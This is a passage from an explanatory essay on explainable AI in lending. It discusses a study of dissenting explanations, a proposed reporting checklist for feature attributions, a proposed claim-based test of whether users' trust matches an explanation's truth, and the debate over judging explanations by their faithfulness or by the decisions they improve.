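The lender could also show both explanations. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested a version of this in which the opposing explanation came from a second model that had reached the opposite answer. They had 178 people judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews came from a set of 1,600 about Chicago hotels, half of them real TripAdvisor reviews and half written by paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website.

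The main model was 87% accurate and the second 79%. The researchers used reviews on which the two disagreed, and chose them so that the main model was wrong on 8 of the 20. Each participant saw the main model's answers in one of four ways:

- with no explanation
- with highlighted words that supported the answer
- with those words, plus the second model's opposite answer and the words that supported it
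- with the main model's own words for and against its answer

People who saw the second model's explanation followed the main model's wrong answers less often than people who saw only the supporting words (p < 0.001). They also followed them less often than people who saw words for and against from the main model alone (p = 0.009), so the extra information on the screen doesn't explain the whole effect. Of the four groups, the one that saw the second model's explanation reported the least trust in the AI.

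Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues count this in favour of dissenting explanations, because people relied less on wrong answers without doing worse overall. But if accuracy stayed exactly the same, people also rejected one more right answer for each additional wrong answer they rejected.

Other figures from the experiment support this reading. The researchers measured how often people agreed with the main model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.34 for people who saw one explanation and about 0.12 for a separate group of 45 who never saw the AI's answers. People who saw the dissenting explanation agreed with the model about as much as that separate group did, so they seem to have largely gone back to their own judgement.

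Ignoring the model did not make people less accurate in this experiment, since people alone got 61% of the reviews right and the main model got 60%. But ignoring a model that is right much more often than its users could make their decisions worse. The experiment also covered only one task.

A dissenting explanation is weak evidence that a decision is wrong, because a provider can produce one for almost any decision. Reingold and colleagues trained a simple model on 320 reviews plus the review in question with its label reversed. This model gave the reversed answer for that review 91% of the time and was still 84% accurate overall.

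The experiment also didn't test two explanations of the same model. Showing an applicant that SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree might have a quite different effect, since both explain the same refusal. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues built their tool for that kind of conflict but didn't measure reliance, and only one of the three specialists who tried it reported understanding why the model made its prediction.

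In one of their examples, from the German Credit data, three attribution methods agreed about the effect of applicants' other instalment plans, but the model's own decision rules pointed the other way. The choice of methods to display therefore matters, because leaving out the rules would have hidden the disagreement. Part of this conflict may come from how the tool counts rules, since a rule that applies to very few people counts as much as one that applies to many.

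### A checklist for reporting an attribution

Whichever option a provider chooses, readers need to know what the numbers mean. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that anyone who publishes or relies on an attribution should report, and illustrate the list with a short report on a credit-risk model.

| | What to report | In the credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the exact output the attribution explains | Boosted trees; the probability of default |
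| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any changes to the numbers before display | The 14 columns of the credit data |
| 3 | The reference input or group | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4 | What the method does with missing features | Marginal value function |
| 5 | The path or sampling plan | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties the method has and lacks | Has completeness, among others |
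| 7 | Approximations, random seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
| 8 | The result of a randomisation test | Passed |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known weaknesses that may apply | Income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The list is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and even this example doesn't fully meet it, because the ninth item lacks a measure of stability. The list also covers only attributions. For someone facing a conflict, the main gap is that no item records which other methods the provider ran and whether they gave different reasons. A lender could try five methods, publish the most convenient result and still complete all ten items truthfully. An eleventh item should therefore list every method the provider tried on the decision and where the results differed.

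A refused applicant needs to know whom the lender compared her with, which reasons its explanation methods agreed on, and which remain uncertain. She doesn't need infidelity scores, which the lender can keep in the full record for a regulator or court.

### A test that compares trust with truth

The checklist can't show whether people trust one kind of explanation more than it deserves compared with another kind. Each kind has its own faithfulness tests, and nobody can compare an infidelity of 0.012 with a model that acknowledges 70% of hints. Researchers could put all of them on one scale by turning every explanation into claims about what the model would do, as in these examples for the refused applicant:

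| Kind | Explanation | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Debts added the most to your risk | Resetting her debts to the average lowers the estimate more than resetting any other feature |
| Counterfactual | With €8,000 of debt, we would have approved you | The model approves the same application with €8,000 of debt |
| Self-explanation | Eight months in your job is too short | Changing eight months to eight years lowers the estimate by at least 3 points |
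| Circuit | These components respond to missed payments and raise your risk | With the components switched off, deleting her missed payments changes the estimate by less than 1 point |

Users would see the decision and its explanation, and say whether they accept each claim. The researchers would then run the model to find out which claims are true.

In a hypothetical case, one kind of explanation yields 100 claims, 60 true and 40 false. Users accept 55 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. Their false acceptance rate is 75% (30 of 40), and about 35% of the claims they accept (30 of 85) are false.

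The researchers would repeat the test for each kind on the same decisions, so that one kind couldn't do better just because it had easier cases. Suppose a second kind yields 90 true claims out of 100:

| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| True claims that users accept | 55 of 60 (92%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| False claims that users accept | 30 of 40 (75%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
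| All claims that users accept | 85 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

A questionnaire might correctly find that people trust the first kind more. The test would also show that the second kind deserves more trust, and that users are better at telling true claims from false ones with it. The gap between the acceptance rates for true and false claims is 40 percentage points with the second kind and 17 with the first.

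A control group should judge the same claims without explanations. If it accepted 70% of the false ones, the explanations would account for only 5 of the 75 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on how the claims are written. "Her debts affected the estimate" is almost always true, while "resetting her debts lowers the estimate by exactly 11 points" is almost always false. The researchers should therefore fix the wording and the thresholds before they run the model. Attributions are harder to test because a Shapley value doesn't measure what will happen when one feature changes. A claim based on one may be false because a reader drew the wrong inference, even if the calculation was correct. If most readers make that inference, the claim still belongs in the test, but the researchers should report it separately from claims that follow from the method itself.

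### Cost, sample size and empty explanations

The false acceptance rate is calculated only from false claims, so it is hardest to measure for the most accurate kinds of explanation, which make the fewest. The 75% for the first kind has a margin of error of about 13 points. For the second kind, 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

To have a good chance of telling 75% from 60%, the researchers would need judgements of about 150 false claims for each kind. That means about 380 claims if 40% are false, but about 1,500 if only 10% are. They would need even more if each person judged several claims, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

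Reingold and colleagues paid online participants at most $4.50 for 20 judgements. At that rate, having five people judge each of 380 claims would cost about $430, so online participants are not the main expense. Loan officers would cost much more.

Checking the claims can also take many model runs or much of a researcher's time. One or two runs can be enough to check a counterfactual, but a language model's output varies, so it may need many more. Running the original and the changed application 100 times each for 380 claims would take 76,000 runs. For circuits, a researcher needs access to the model's internals and time to find and label each one.

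Some explanations contain no checkable claim. For example, "We considered your financial situation as a whole" is compatible with anything the model might do. The researchers shouldn't leave such explanations out, because a provider could then improve its score by being vague. They should report the share of explanations with no checkable claim alongside the other results. They should also ask users how much they trust these explanations, because a vague explanation that raises trust is acting as a placebo.

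### The case for and against testing claims

Moshkovitz and colleagues give the strongest support for this kind of test. They argue that research on explanations lacks a clear sign of progress. Of the 617 conference papers they examined, 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. They ask researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute and to test faithfulness against a stated objective. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, their co-author Srinivas (2026) advises researchers to consider removing claims that are not easily falsifiable. A lender could apply the same rule to the reasons it sends to applicants.

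They also answer three objections to putting foundations first. The first is that the field is too young, and that refining today's broken methods would waste effort. They reply that clear goals and tests would also apply to future methods. The second is that quick, informal methods help practitioners sooner. They accept this but think it leads to more dead ends in the long run. The third is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers had measurable gains in accuracy to guide them, and explanation research has no equivalent.

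However, the same paper gives reasons to doubt that a score across all kinds of explanation would be that equivalent. It argues against a single universal benchmark because tasks and users differ, and says studies should measure whether people do a task better instead of whether they find an explanation faithful. A counterfactual saying that an applicant would have succeeded if she were ten years younger would pass the claim test if it were true, but it would be useless to her. In a personal reflection, Srinivas is more hopeful about a shared target and compares it to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that gave computer vision a common measure of progress.

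Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, go further and define an explanation's value entirely by the decisions it improves. They propose three measurements, each a difference between two average scores on a task:

| Value | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | *R*(case) − *R*(nothing) | The most that anyone could gain from the details of each case |
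| Complementary | *R*(case) − *R*(human decisions) | How much of that people don't already capture |
| Behavioural | *B*(with) − *B*(without) | How much people's scores rise when they get the explanation |

*R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows the relevant probabilities and has only the information in brackets. *B* is the score of real people. In one example, a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for not doing a biopsy. With real hospital data, the theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score without any details of the case. If this value had been close to zero, no explanation could have helped much, and a user study would have wasted money.

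They also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation that a program calculates from the case and the prediction, because she already has both. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman's blog post on the paper, says such explanations can still help real people notice information they would otherwise have missed.

On this view, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In the paper's re-analysis of an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlights from LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points and randomly chosen highlights raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights would do badly in the claim test because they contain no information about the model.

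This is a good reason not to treat an explanation's truth as a measure of its usefulness, but it also shows a weakness in measuring only people's decisions. Random words can't have taught people how the model worked. They may have made people read more closely, or follow an AI that was usually right. If people were just following the AI, the gain would disappear with a less accurate one.

People can also want something from an explanation that a task score doesn't measure. A commenter on Hullman's post imagines an AI that rejects a loan applicant, with the explanation that she has less job security because she is trans. The explanation shows the loan officer a reason he isn't willing to act on, so he approves her, though his measured accuracy might fall. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the score doesn't capture everything that matters.

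The right test therefore depends on who receives the explanation. Loan officers use it to decide whether to follow the model, so the lender should measure whether it improves their decisions, with random explanations as a control. A refused applicant uses it to understand or challenge the refusal, and a false reason could lead her to challenge the wrong thing. For her, the lender should test whether the explanation's claims are true, even if the same explanation has already improved its officers' decisions.
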